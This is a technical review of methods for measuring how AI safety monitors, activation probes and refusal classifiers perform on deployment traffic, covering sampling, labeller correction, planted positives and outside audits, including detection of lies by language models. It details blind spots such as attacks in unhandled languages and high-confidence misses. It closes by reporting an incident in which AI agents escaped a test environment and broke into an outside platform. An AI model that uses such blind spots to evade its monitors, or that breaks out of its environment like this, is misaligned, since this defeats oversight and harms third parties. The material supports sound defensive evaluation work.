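| Fine-tuning or a new model version | Validate probes, prompted judges and monitors of replies again. Retrain or realign a probe if its AUC has fallen, then reset its threshold. |
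| New standing instructions or prompt format | Run stored prompts in the new format, reset the threshold and measure recall. |
| Quantisation | Run stored prompts again, and validate fully if the error rates have moved. |
| New batch size, number format or hardware | Compare verdicts item by item on stored prompts and fixed replies. |
| New user group, language or product feature | Label a sample of the new traffic. |
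| New policy | Label examples under the new rules, even if no score has changed. |

Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. In most tests, it ranked the probes better than simple averages from past updates did, but Duan recommends it only for deciding which probes to check first. Operators won't always know that something has changed, and a drift test may not detect a fall in accuracy, so they should also label a small random sample of traffic at regular intervals.

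## Estimating performance on deployment data from few labels

Labeling some live traffic is the surest way to find out how a monitor performs on it, but this is expensive when positives are rare. Precision is easy to measure because reviewers read the conversations the monitor flags and can count the real cases. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the positives the monitor did not flag, which normally nobody reads.

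Suppose a monitor screens a million conversations and flags 1,000. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged conversations and find 100 real cases. Precision is about 20%, so about 200 of the 1,000 flags are correct, give or take 25. To look for misses, the reviewers also read a random 3,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find no real cases.

This does not show that recall is close to 100%. If a share q of the unflagged conversations are positive, a random sample of n contains none with a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. That probability stays above 5% until q reaches about 3/n, so with 95% confidence

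misses ≤ (3 / 3,000) × 999,000 = 999

and recall could be as low as 200 / (200 + 999), or 17%. A single positive in the sample would have changed the estimate from 0 misses to 333, and the estimated recall from 100% to 38%.

Lowering the limit to 20 misses, which would put recall at 91% or more, requires about 150,000 labels (3 × 999,000 / 20). At one minute each, that is 2,500 hours of reading. The limit is this low only if every label is negative. If the monitor had missed exactly 20 positives, a sample of that size would contain about three of them, and the limit would be higher than 20.

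### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Most misses probably have scores just below the threshold, so the team can take more of its labels from there. It divides the unflagged conversations into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and scales up the results. If band h has N conversations, of which the reviewers label n and find k positives, then

misses = Σₕ Nₕ × kₕ / nₕ

Suppose the team spends another 3,000 labels this way.

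| Band | Conversations | Labels | Positives found | Misses per positive found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Lower scores | 989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 989 | 0 |

Estimated recall is now 200 / 400, or 50%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have had a 55% chance of containing none of these 200 misses, so it is unsurprising that the first sample contained none.

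However, the worst case has barely changed. The two samples together include about 3,970 conversations from the lower band, all negative, which is consistent with about 750 misses there, so recall could still be as low as 17%. Sampling near the threshold helps find misses but does little to rule out misses at much lower scores, and a monitor may well give some attacks very low scores on unfamiliar data.

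For a fixed number of labels, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate. It divides the labels among the bands in proportion to Nₕ√(qₕ(1 − qₕ)), where Nₕ is the number of conversations in a band and qₕ is the share that are positive. If one conversation in 10,000 in the lower band were positive, that band should get 88% of the labels, but if it were one in a million, the band should get 41%. However, qₕ is what the team is trying to estimate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates the rule by using another model to judge which test questions are difficult. The method needed substantially fewer expert labels than random sampling for the same precision, but the experiments covered only questions whose answers a program can match to a standard form.

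Instead of using bands, a team can give every conversation its own probability of selection. If each of m draws selects conversation i with probability pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

misses = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. For a fixed number of labels, this raised the share of positives in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. An operator can use such an estimate to calculate recall by dividing the number of correct alarms by the estimated number of positives.

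The method requires every conversation to have a known chance of selection above zero, so a team can't exclude those that look obviously safe. The risk score doesn't have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues degraded it in a simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the confidence interval became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval. Selecting conversations in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Using the score's fourth power instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as proportional selection did, because an occasional low-scoring positive then had a very large weight. If a small sample contains no such positive, the calculated interval can be far too narrow.

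Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine bands with unequal selection inside each band. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave about one-ninth the expected squared error of 100 random labels, but on another digit dataset, unequal selection without bands did better. The paper did not test language-model monitors, but researchers use similar designs for language models. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) groups pairs of replies by whether a language-model judge called both, one or neither harmful. People labelled a sample from each group, and the analysis weighted their labels to represent the full set of prompts.

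### Using a second detector

Another way to find misses is to run a different detector on the same traffic and have people check its alarms. If the second detector finds n₂ real positives and the monitor also flagged m of them, then

recall = m / n₂

Suppose the second detector finds 150 real positives, of which the monitor flagged 75. The monitor's estimated recall is then 50%, with a margin of error of eight percentage points, and its 200 correct alarms imply an estimated total of 400 positives. Biologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes its use with two inspectors, based on how many defects each found alone and how many both found.

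The calculation assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch the positives the second detector finds as the positives the second detector misses. This is probably false for two detectors trained on similar benchmarks, because they tend to miss the same positives. Suppose the traffic also contains 600 attacks in a language that neither detector handles. None of the counts change, so the estimate is still 50%, but true recall is 200 / 1,000, or 20%. A probe paired with a classifier that reads text may share fewer blind spots than two probes would. If the detectors specialise in different attacks, the estimate is too low.

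Unchecked alarms also distort the result. If the second detector raised 150 false alarms that the monitor did not, and nobody checked them, n₂ would be 300 and estimated recall would be 25%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes the same problem in medical records, where false positives appeared to inflate an estimate of breast cancer recurrences. It replaces one of the two sources with a random sample, which makes the sources independent by design. But for a monitor, that means finding positives by random sampling again.

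### Planting known positives

An operator can also insert conversations known to be positive into live traffic. If the monitor flags k of K planted conversations, the estimate is

recall = k / K

If the monitor flags 270 of 300 planted positives, recall would be 90%, with a margin of error of about three points. The team doesn't have to search for positives and can plant as many as it likes. Planting positives also tests the rest of the system. For example, if the software cuts off long inputs before they reach the monitor, attacks planted at the end of long inputs will reveal the problem. Cases planted in the review queue can show how often reviewers overlook a real one.

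But the estimate is right only if the monitor is as likely to catch a planted positive as a real one. If the 300 conversations come from the benchmark, the 90% is benchmark recall measured again, and recall on real attacks could still be 50%. Copying attacks the monitor caught earlier has the same problem, because it can already detect those. Positives from a random sample of unflagged traffic or from a second detector would make a harder test, though a test made up only of attacks the monitor missed would underestimate recall. The narrow margin of error reflects only the number of planted cases, not how realistic they are.

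### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

A language model can label far more conversations than people can, but it makes mistakes. People do too, and the same correction applies to both. Write r for the labeller's recall, f for its false positive rate and θ for the true share of positives. The labeller then calls a share p of the conversations positive, where

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

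θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with r and f measured on human-labelled examples.

Suppose a language model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% labels all 999,000 unflagged conversations, which contain 200 real positives. It finds 180 of them and wrongly labels another 999 conversations positive. Counting all 1,179 positive labels as misses would put the monitor's recall at 15%. The correction gives (1,179 − 999) / 0.899, or 200 misses.

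When positives are this rare, the correction is very sensitive to the labeller's false positive rate. If the true rate were 0.11% and the team used 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be 311 misses instead of 200. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 384,000 human labels, more than the 150,000 needed to search for misses directly. Dobi and colleagues note that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the measured positives false. They therefore design their labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives, and they check the labeller on items drawn in the same way as the main sample because its error rates on conveniently chosen examples may differ.

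In this example, the labeller works better as a filter. People could read the 1,179 conversations it labelled positive and confirm the 180 real ones, which would show that the monitor's recall is at most about 53%. The other 20 misses are among the nearly one million conversations it labelled negative, so the labeller's own recall now limits how many misses people can find. The confirmed misses are still useful for estimating the monitor's recall and retraining it.

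The correction also assumes that r and f are the same on the human-labelled examples and the new data. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays correct under pure prevalence shift, which leaves the labeller's error rates unchanged. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same condition for comparing two models with a judge, namely that the judge must be equally accurate on both models' answers.

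Judges often fail to meet this condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured r − f for judges that marked answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, r − f was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Since the correction divides by r − f, a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in p − f by about 11. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model before trusting a corrected result.

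Safety judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a reply to an adversarial prompt is harmful. Their accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the reply, and many performed close to random guessing. Averaging the judgments of several judges did not produce a clear correlation with human assessments, so more machine labels would not have solved the problem.

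Researchers can also use a labeller to check a dataset's labels instead of a monitor. *Telling FIBS* (2026) had Claude Fable 5 relabel random samples from a collection for training deception probes. The aim was 95% confidence, across all 29 tests together, that at most 5% of the labels in each part were wrong. Requiring that confidence for all the tests together makes each one stricter, so a part with no errors needs about 125 checked labels instead of 59. Every part passed except DolusChat, where 5 of 299 labels were wrong, one more than the test allowed. Overall, an estimated 0.74% of labels were wrong. Because Claude's verdicts were the standard, the tests put a limit only on how often the labels disagree with Claude, and they miss any mistakes that Claude shares with the original labels.

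### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a labeller's average error without estimating r and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the machine labels on a large dataset, then subtract their average error on a small sample that people have also labelled. If ŷ is the machine's label and y the human one,

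θ = (1/N) Σᵢ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − yⱼ)

where the first sum covers the N conversations with only machine labels and the second the n with both. The 95% margin of error is

±1.96 √(s²(ŷ − y)/n + s²(ŷ)/N)

where s² is the variance. Since N is large, the first term matters most, and it is small if the machine and the reviewers rarely disagree.

A busier monitor might raise 100,000 alarms, 20% of them real. A language model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% labels all of them, and people label a random 500. The model's labels alone would put precision at 22%. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 3.5 points, and combining the two sets reduces this to 2.2 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 1,300.

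The method does much worse on the search for misses. In the earlier example, the labeller is wrong about 1,019 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations, five times the number of real positives. Its errors therefore vary more than the thing the team wants to measure, and the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide as with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by multiplying the machine's contribution by a factor λ, chosen from the data:

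θ = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ + λ [(1/N) Σᵢ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ ŷⱼ]

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. With enough data, using the best λ prevents a poor labeller from making the estimate worse than it would be with human labels alone, but the labeller still doesn't help much. In this example, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 14%.

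Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labelled examples have a different prevalence from the new data. The better choice depends on which labels a team has. A team that can label a random sample of current traffic should generally use prediction-powered inference, because random sampling keeps the estimate valid whatever errors the automated labeller makes. A team with only an older labelled set needs the correction, and has to assume that the labeller's error rates have not changed.

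The original method also assumes that the labeller learned from other data. If a team has to train it on the same few human labels, it will look more accurate on those labels than it is on new data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) addresses this case and reports that its method made better use of the labels than setting some aside for training.

### Estimates that use no deployment labels

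Importance weighting reuses the labelled benchmark by giving more weight to the kinds of example that are more common in deployment. The estimated error rate is the average over benchmark items of

[P_deployment(x) / P_benchmark(x)] × (1 if the classifier is wrong about x, otherwise 0)

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's harmless conversations contain program code, and the false positive rate is 5% on those and 0.5% on the rest, or 0.95% overall. If half of all harmless conversations in deployment contain code, reweighting the benchmark to match gives each conversation with code a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56. The estimated false positive rate becomes 2.75%. Reweighting assumes pure covariate shift, and that the benchmark contains every kind of input found in deployment. It could not correct for code if the benchmark had none. This example also assumes that the benchmark's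 conversations with code resemble those in deployment.

Prevalence shift calls for a different estimate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly labels 5% of patients positive, and the doctors want to know the true rate. The method starts from the confusion matrix, a table of how often each combination of verdict and correct label occurs in the labelled data. If C is this matrix and μ lists the share of each verdict in the new data, then

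w = C⁻¹μ

gives the ratio of new to old prevalence for each class. With two classes, this is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the classifier as its own labeller. It requires labelled examples of every class, a classifier whose verdicts carry some information, and pure prevalence shift. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares it with a maximum-likelihood method that uses the classifier's probabilities as if they were the true ones.

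The monitor in the main example shows how this can fail. Suppose it had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.08% on its benchmark. It flagged 0.1% of the million conversations, so the estimated prevalence is (0.1% − 0.08%) / (90% − 0.08%), or about 222 positives. That would mean 200 correct alarms, 800 false ones and 22 misses. The reviewers' precision of 20% is consistent with this estimate, but also with 400 positives and a recall of 50%. Because both cases produce 200 correct alarms and 800 false ones, reviewing the flagged conversations can't distinguish them.

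In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even with perfect knowledge of the labelled benchmark and the deployment inputs, no method can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment unless assumptions about the shift also determine P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input. Without such assumptions, the same inputs could have different labels, and the classifier could have different error rates.

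A small invented case shows why. In a benchmark where half the conversations are attacks, 90% of attacks and 30% of harmless conversations contain code. The classifier flags everything with code, and is right 80% of the time. In deployment, 36% of conversations contain code. Two assumptions fit this observation:

| | Prevalence shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | How often each class contains code | How often code means an attack |
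| Share of attacks | 10% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 72% | 83% |
| Precision | 25% | 75% |
| Recall | 90% | 77% |

Labelling 20 flagged conversations would probably be enough to choose between the columns, since about 5 would be attacks under one column and 15 under the other. More unlabelled conversations would not help. If the definition of an attack had also changed, neither column would be right.

Other methods predict accuracy from the classifier's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of benchmark items below it equals the benchmark error rate. The share of deployment items below the same threshold is then the predicted error rate. For example, if a classifier is wrong on 5% of the benchmark and 5% of benchmark items have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7, and a deployment set with 12% of items below it has a predicted error rate of 12%.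 On image and text datasets with various shifts, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, so it can't reveal attacks that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. Even a correct prediction of accuracy would be of little use for the monitor in the main example, which is right about 99.9% of conversations but misses half the attacks.

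Confidence methods for language models depend on similar assumptions. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) reports that estimators trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly learn which kinds of question were easy in their training data, and that this does not transfer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for its method when the language of the questions changed, compared with 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. However, the paper notes that the method's formal guarantee does not hold under this shift.

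Agreement between models can also help predict accuracy, and measuring it requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, for many neural networks and datasets, the straight line relating agreement between pairs of networks on the original data to their agreement on shifted data is nearly the same as the line for accuracy. A tester can therefore use the agreement line to predict accuracy on new data. This method fails if the networks make the same mistakes, as when two detectors miss the same kinds of cases.

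A more modest use of unlabelled data is to decide when to collect labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a shift detector on four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The detector caught 91.5% of the shifts and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the unchanged streams. An operator could respond to an alarm by labelling a new sample, reserving some of the labels for the conversations that the monitor scored lowest.

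## Tests on real data by developers and outside auditors

Estimating how a monitor performs in use requires some data from deployment, and most of the studies described so far had none. Test data varies widely in how close it is to real use. The table lists four kinds, from furthest to closest.

| Test data | What testers can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Whether the classifier can learn the target, and how one controlled change affects it | Whether it works on text that people wrote |
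| Public real conversations | How it handles human wording, mistakes and unexpected requests | How often it errs with the operator's own users and instructions |
| Stored traffic | How often it wrongly flags those users, and how rare positives are | Whether the traffic has changed since, and whether the live software works |
| Live traffic, in silence | How many alarms it raises now, on inputs exactly as the live system processes them | How users react once alarms have consequences |

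Testing on public conversations can already reveal large errors. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues' probes raised far more false alarms on WildChat conversations than on curated instructions. But the WildChat conversations came from another service's users.

In silent running, the classifier scores live conversations but nobody acts on its alarms. This is particularly useful for probes, because they can use the activations from the original conversation. Operators are more likely to have stored text than activations. One layer's activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers per token, so at two bytes per number they take about 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token conversation and 16 terabytes for a million such conversations. A test on stored traffic therefore usually means running the text through the model again, perhaps with a newer version of the model or different standing instructions.

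None of these tests supplies labels for real traffic, so someone still has to read a sample of it.

### From synthetic text to public data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) measured the change between the first two rows of the table. Its probes detect conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples by inventing pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then writing a message for each, varying the tone, length, style and language.

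The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with this data and tested them on six outside datasets.

| Test set | Content | Average length (tokens) | Vocabulary shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test set | Messages by GPT-4o | 99 | 0.02 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot | 276 | 1.77 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 804 | 2.11 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 785 | 1.76 |
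| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 328 | 2.50 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 170 | 1.81 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 23 | 0.82 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word frequencies in the test set and in the training data,

Σ_w P_test(w) log [P_test(w) / P_train(w)]

which is zero if the frequencies are identical.

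AUC was above 0.99 on the synthetic test set and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested as a monitor.

A classifier based on word frequencies did far worse than the probes on the outside datasets, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Single words could still cause errors. A probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency".

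Vocabulary shift did not predict performance well. Aya Redteaming was the closest of the six to the training data in vocabulary, but the AUC was 0.90 on it, compared with 0.95 on HH-RLHF. Disagreement over labels may explain part of the difference. When the researchers labelled samples themselves, any two of them agreed on 58% of the Aya prompts and 80% of the HH-RLHF conversations.

The test data that McKenzie and colleagues describe as real-world differs from deployment data. ToolACE is synthetic, and three of the other datasets contain medical reports, consultations or social media posts rather than messages to a language model. The researchers also removed texts whose stakes GPT-4o rated as middling, which made the test easier than live traffic in one respect, because a deployed monitor has to score those texts too. GPT-4o both wrote the training examples and labelled the test sets, so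 the AUC partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. Its labels seem reasonable, though, since the researchers agreed with them 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78%).

Some errors would be hard to find without an operator's own data. Quoting a stock price is usually routine, but in ToolACE it can be high-stakes because the model supplies real-time trading information for a financial company. The probes missed many such cases. A public dataset can include a few of these situations, but it can't cover every operator's circumstances.

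### What a few real examples add

Four of the outside datasets had separate development sets, and McKenzie and colleagues took extra training examples from these. Fine-tuning the synthetic-data probe on 32 of the examples, half of them high-stakes, improved its AUC. With more examples, it outperformed the strongest prompted language model. Even when 256 real examples were available, probes trained on both synthetic and real examples did better than probes trained on real examples alone. Each dataset had equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts, so the probe could not have improved just by recognising which dataset a text came from.

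Collecting 32 examples is easy only if positives are common. If one conversation in 100 is high-stakes, an operator has to read about 1,600 random conversations to find 16 positives. If only one in 10,000 is high-stakes, the operator has to read about 160,000.

High-stakes conversations also seem to be an unusually favourable target. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared them with two other targets, replies that could injure someone and replies that follow the user's instruction. The high-stakes tests reused four of the datasets above. For every target, a probe on Gemma 3 27B had an AUC of about 0.98 when trained on examples from the test distribution. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect each target, and the lower scores of probes trained on synthetic data are due to that data.

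To measure how many examples a probe needs, Checkervarty fitted a curve to its AUC after n training examples:

AUC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, k is its steepness, and m is the number of examples needed for half the gain. When the real training examples were of the same kind as the test data, the typical value of m was only 9 to 17 for all three targets. The targets differed in how well one kind of example could replace another.

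| Target | AUC on other kinds of real example | Mixed examples needed to match one of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 4.7 |

An operator can probably start with a few kinds of real example to detect high-stakes conversations, but to detect ignored instructions it needs examples of every important way instructions are ignored. It can also describe its traffic in general terms to the model that writes the synthetic data, without sharing any conversations. When Checkervarty gave that model only a definition and one example, probes for instruction following averaged an AUC of 0.71 even after 590 training examples.

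In every run, Checkervarty used real examples to decide when to stop training these probes, which an operator with no real examples could not do. The results come from one independent researcher and need replication.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Privacy can prevent developers from training on real traffic even when it exists. The Japanese internet company Rakuten wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents and remove them before further processing. It worked with Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inside of AI models. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the vendor's own account of the project, written with Rakuten staff.

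The probes read the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs alongside the one answering users. All the training data was synthetic, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data. The two companies compared three kinds of test data:

- synthetic messages like those in training
- a mixture that included synthetic messages written to match the format and class balance of real ones
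- real production messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length

Comparing results on the first two helps separate the effect of known differences from the effect of unanticipated ones. For example, a developer can imitate the known format of real messages, but not ways of writing an address that nobody thought to describe.

Probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder lost less recall on real messages than probes trained on the activations themselves. This surprised Goodfire, because earlier research had mostly found that such features generalised no better. Goodfire suggests possible reasons, including an unusually large shift, a smaller autoencoder and the Japanese text. Data from one task and one company isn't enough to establish which of these matters.

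Probes compare less favourably with ordinary text classifiers. A small fine-tuned text model did as well as the autoencoder probes when a detection had to match the personal data exactly, and better when covering at least half of it was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are still attractive because adding another one costs almost nothing.

The system divides messages into overlapping pieces of up to 128 tokens, which probably reduced the shift because it made long messages much like short ones for the probe. This works well for phone numbers and addresses, which take up only a few tokens, but would work much less well for a request whose purpose emerges over several messages.

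Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes after these tests. This is one of the few public accounts of a probe tested on a company's real traffic before launch. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the data is private.

### False positives after launch

Google also tested its Gemini probes partly on prompts from its own products. Anthropic went further and measured how often a classifier refuses requests in live use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, and reports refusal rates from the first week after deployment. In the production version, a linear probe checks every conversation first, and the probe and a separate classifier together make the second check.

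A refusal rate is easy to measure because nobody has to label anything. If π is the prevalence of forbidden requests, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

refusal rate = πr + (1 − π)f

The false positive rate is below the refusal rate as long as the classifier flags forbidden requests more often than the average request. Suppose the system refuses 0.1% of requests, and one request in 10,000 is forbidden. The false positive rate is then 0.091% if recall is 90%, and just over 0.1% if recall is zero. So when forbidden requests are rare, the refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate but gives almost no information about recall.

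It is also an average over all users, so it can hide a high error rate in a specialised field. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier study from Anthropic, the classifiers did not refuse a significant share of user traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains much harder ones. If one request in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, these false alarms would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but the classifiers would still block about a quarter of chemists' hard questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so the errors seem to come partly from small classifiers' limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

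Measurements from a working filter also differ from those of a silent run, because users may respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, trying again several times or giving up, all of which change the traffic. Running the classifier silently first gives the operator a baseline for comparison. One week is too short to include events such as an exam season or the arrival of a large new group of users.

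### How much access auditors need

All these tests depended on data that companies control. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied what outside auditors could achieve with different resources. They varied how much of the model's internal computation the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts the auditor had, and how large a neural network the auditor trained to analyse them. They trained an audit network for each combination and measured how well it did. Lines connecting combinations with equal results show how much of one resource can replace another.

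They applied this method to three audits.

To measure fairness, the auditor estimates the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries helped much more than access to the classifier's internal layers, because its outputs already contain the necessary information.

In the manipulation test, the auditor has to detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. When the auditor saw only the reported prediction, AUC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor had. Adding the raw score and all three internal layers raised AUC by about 0.19 on average.

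**Lie detection.** The auditor has to distinguish lies from honest replies in Liars' Bench transcripts of four open language models. In the training examples, the models said whether statements were true or false, and they lied only when instructed to.

The first two audits used small classifiers with five input numbers, so their exact results may not apply to large systems, but they are still relevant to auditing a monitor. A false positive rate is an average of verdicts, like the quantity in the fairness audit, so an auditor measuring it probably needs many labelled conversations more than access to activations. The manipulation audit shows a risk in letting the company run the test, because an auditor who sees only a reported verdict may not be able to tell whether it belongs to the conversation they chose.

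For lie detection, the lowest level of access was the text of the reply. The next level added a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and each further level added activations from one more layer, starting near the output. The table shows the AUC for the largest audit network, averaged over the four models.

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
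| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Also token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also one layer near the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also five earlier layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

One layer with 100 transcripts gave a better result than no layers with 3,000 transcripts. Adding the remaining layers or using a larger audit network helped little. An ordinary logistic regression did about as well in almost every case.

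These results are for the same kind of lies as those in the training data. The auditor's network did not receive the instruction to deceive, but the activations may have reflected it. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It could explain much of the gain from the first layer, since other probes trained on instructed lies appear to have detected the instruction.

### More access and unfamiliar lies

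Without retraining the networks, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to three other kinds of lie from Liars' Bench: wrong choices made because the user has stated a harmful purpose, false denials of knowledge, and a model's false claims about itself. With 3,000 transcripts and full access, AUC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the others.

| Unfamiliar kind of lie | Model | AUC, reply text | AUC, full access |
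|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | Llama | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| Wrong choice | Mistral | 0.455 | 0.471 |
| Wrong choice | Qwen | 0.530 | 0.743 |
| False denial | Llama | 0.539 | 0.559 |
| False denial | Mistral | 0.405 | 0.678 |
| False denial | Qwen | 0.628 | 0.870 |
| False claim about itself | Llama | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| False claim about itself | Gemma | 0.654 | 0.793 |

Full access gave a higher AUC than text alone in every row. The finding that more access can hurt comes from adding activations to token probabilities. On wrong choices, token probabilities raised the AUC to 0.570 for Llama and 0.558 for Mistral, and adding activations then lowered it to the values in the table. For Qwen, the change was within the margin of error.

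The evidence that more access hurts auditors is therefore limited to one kind of lie on two models, where even the best result was only slightly above chance. Doubtful labels may be part of the problem, since Cooney and colleagues found many in a version of this dataset. An auditor with full access can also ignore the activations, so more access hurts only an auditor who uses them without being able to check whether they help. Checking requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar lies.

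More transcripts had a similar effect. With full access, average AUC on unfamiliar lies rose slightly to 0.701 at 300 transcripts, then fell to 0.668 at 3,000. AUC on familiar lies kept rising, so an auditor who looked only at those would have kept adding data. The drop was not universal, as going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered AUC in seven of the eleven combinations of model and test set and raised it in four.

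The kind of training data probably matters more than the amount. Each model had only about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts for each, so the larger training sets mostly added transcripts of the same statements. Checkervarty's results suggest that adding a few examples of a new kind of lie would have helped more than adding thousands of transcripts of the kind already in the training data.

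### Why outsiders rarely see deployment data

In Goyal and colleagues' study, "data" means queries the auditor sends or transcripts from a benchmark. They mention deployment logs only as a resource that later work could add, so the study does not measure how much real traffic would help an auditor. Real traffic may be the most important resource for testing a monitor, because an auditor cannot use activations or extra benchmark examples to measure how often the monitor wrongly flags a company's users.

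Companies withhold real data mainly to protect privacy and trade secrets. Conversations can contain medical details, business plans or personal data about people who never used the service. Removing names is not always enough, because the rest of a conversation may identify its author. As for trade secrets, Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary access to a model to reconstruct some of its characteristics, extract training data or train a competing model on its replies. Traffic could also reveal who a company's customers are and what they use the product for.

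Outside auditors can get limited access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe how METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. The breach began in a test, not in conversations with customers, so user privacy was probably not the main reason for these limits.

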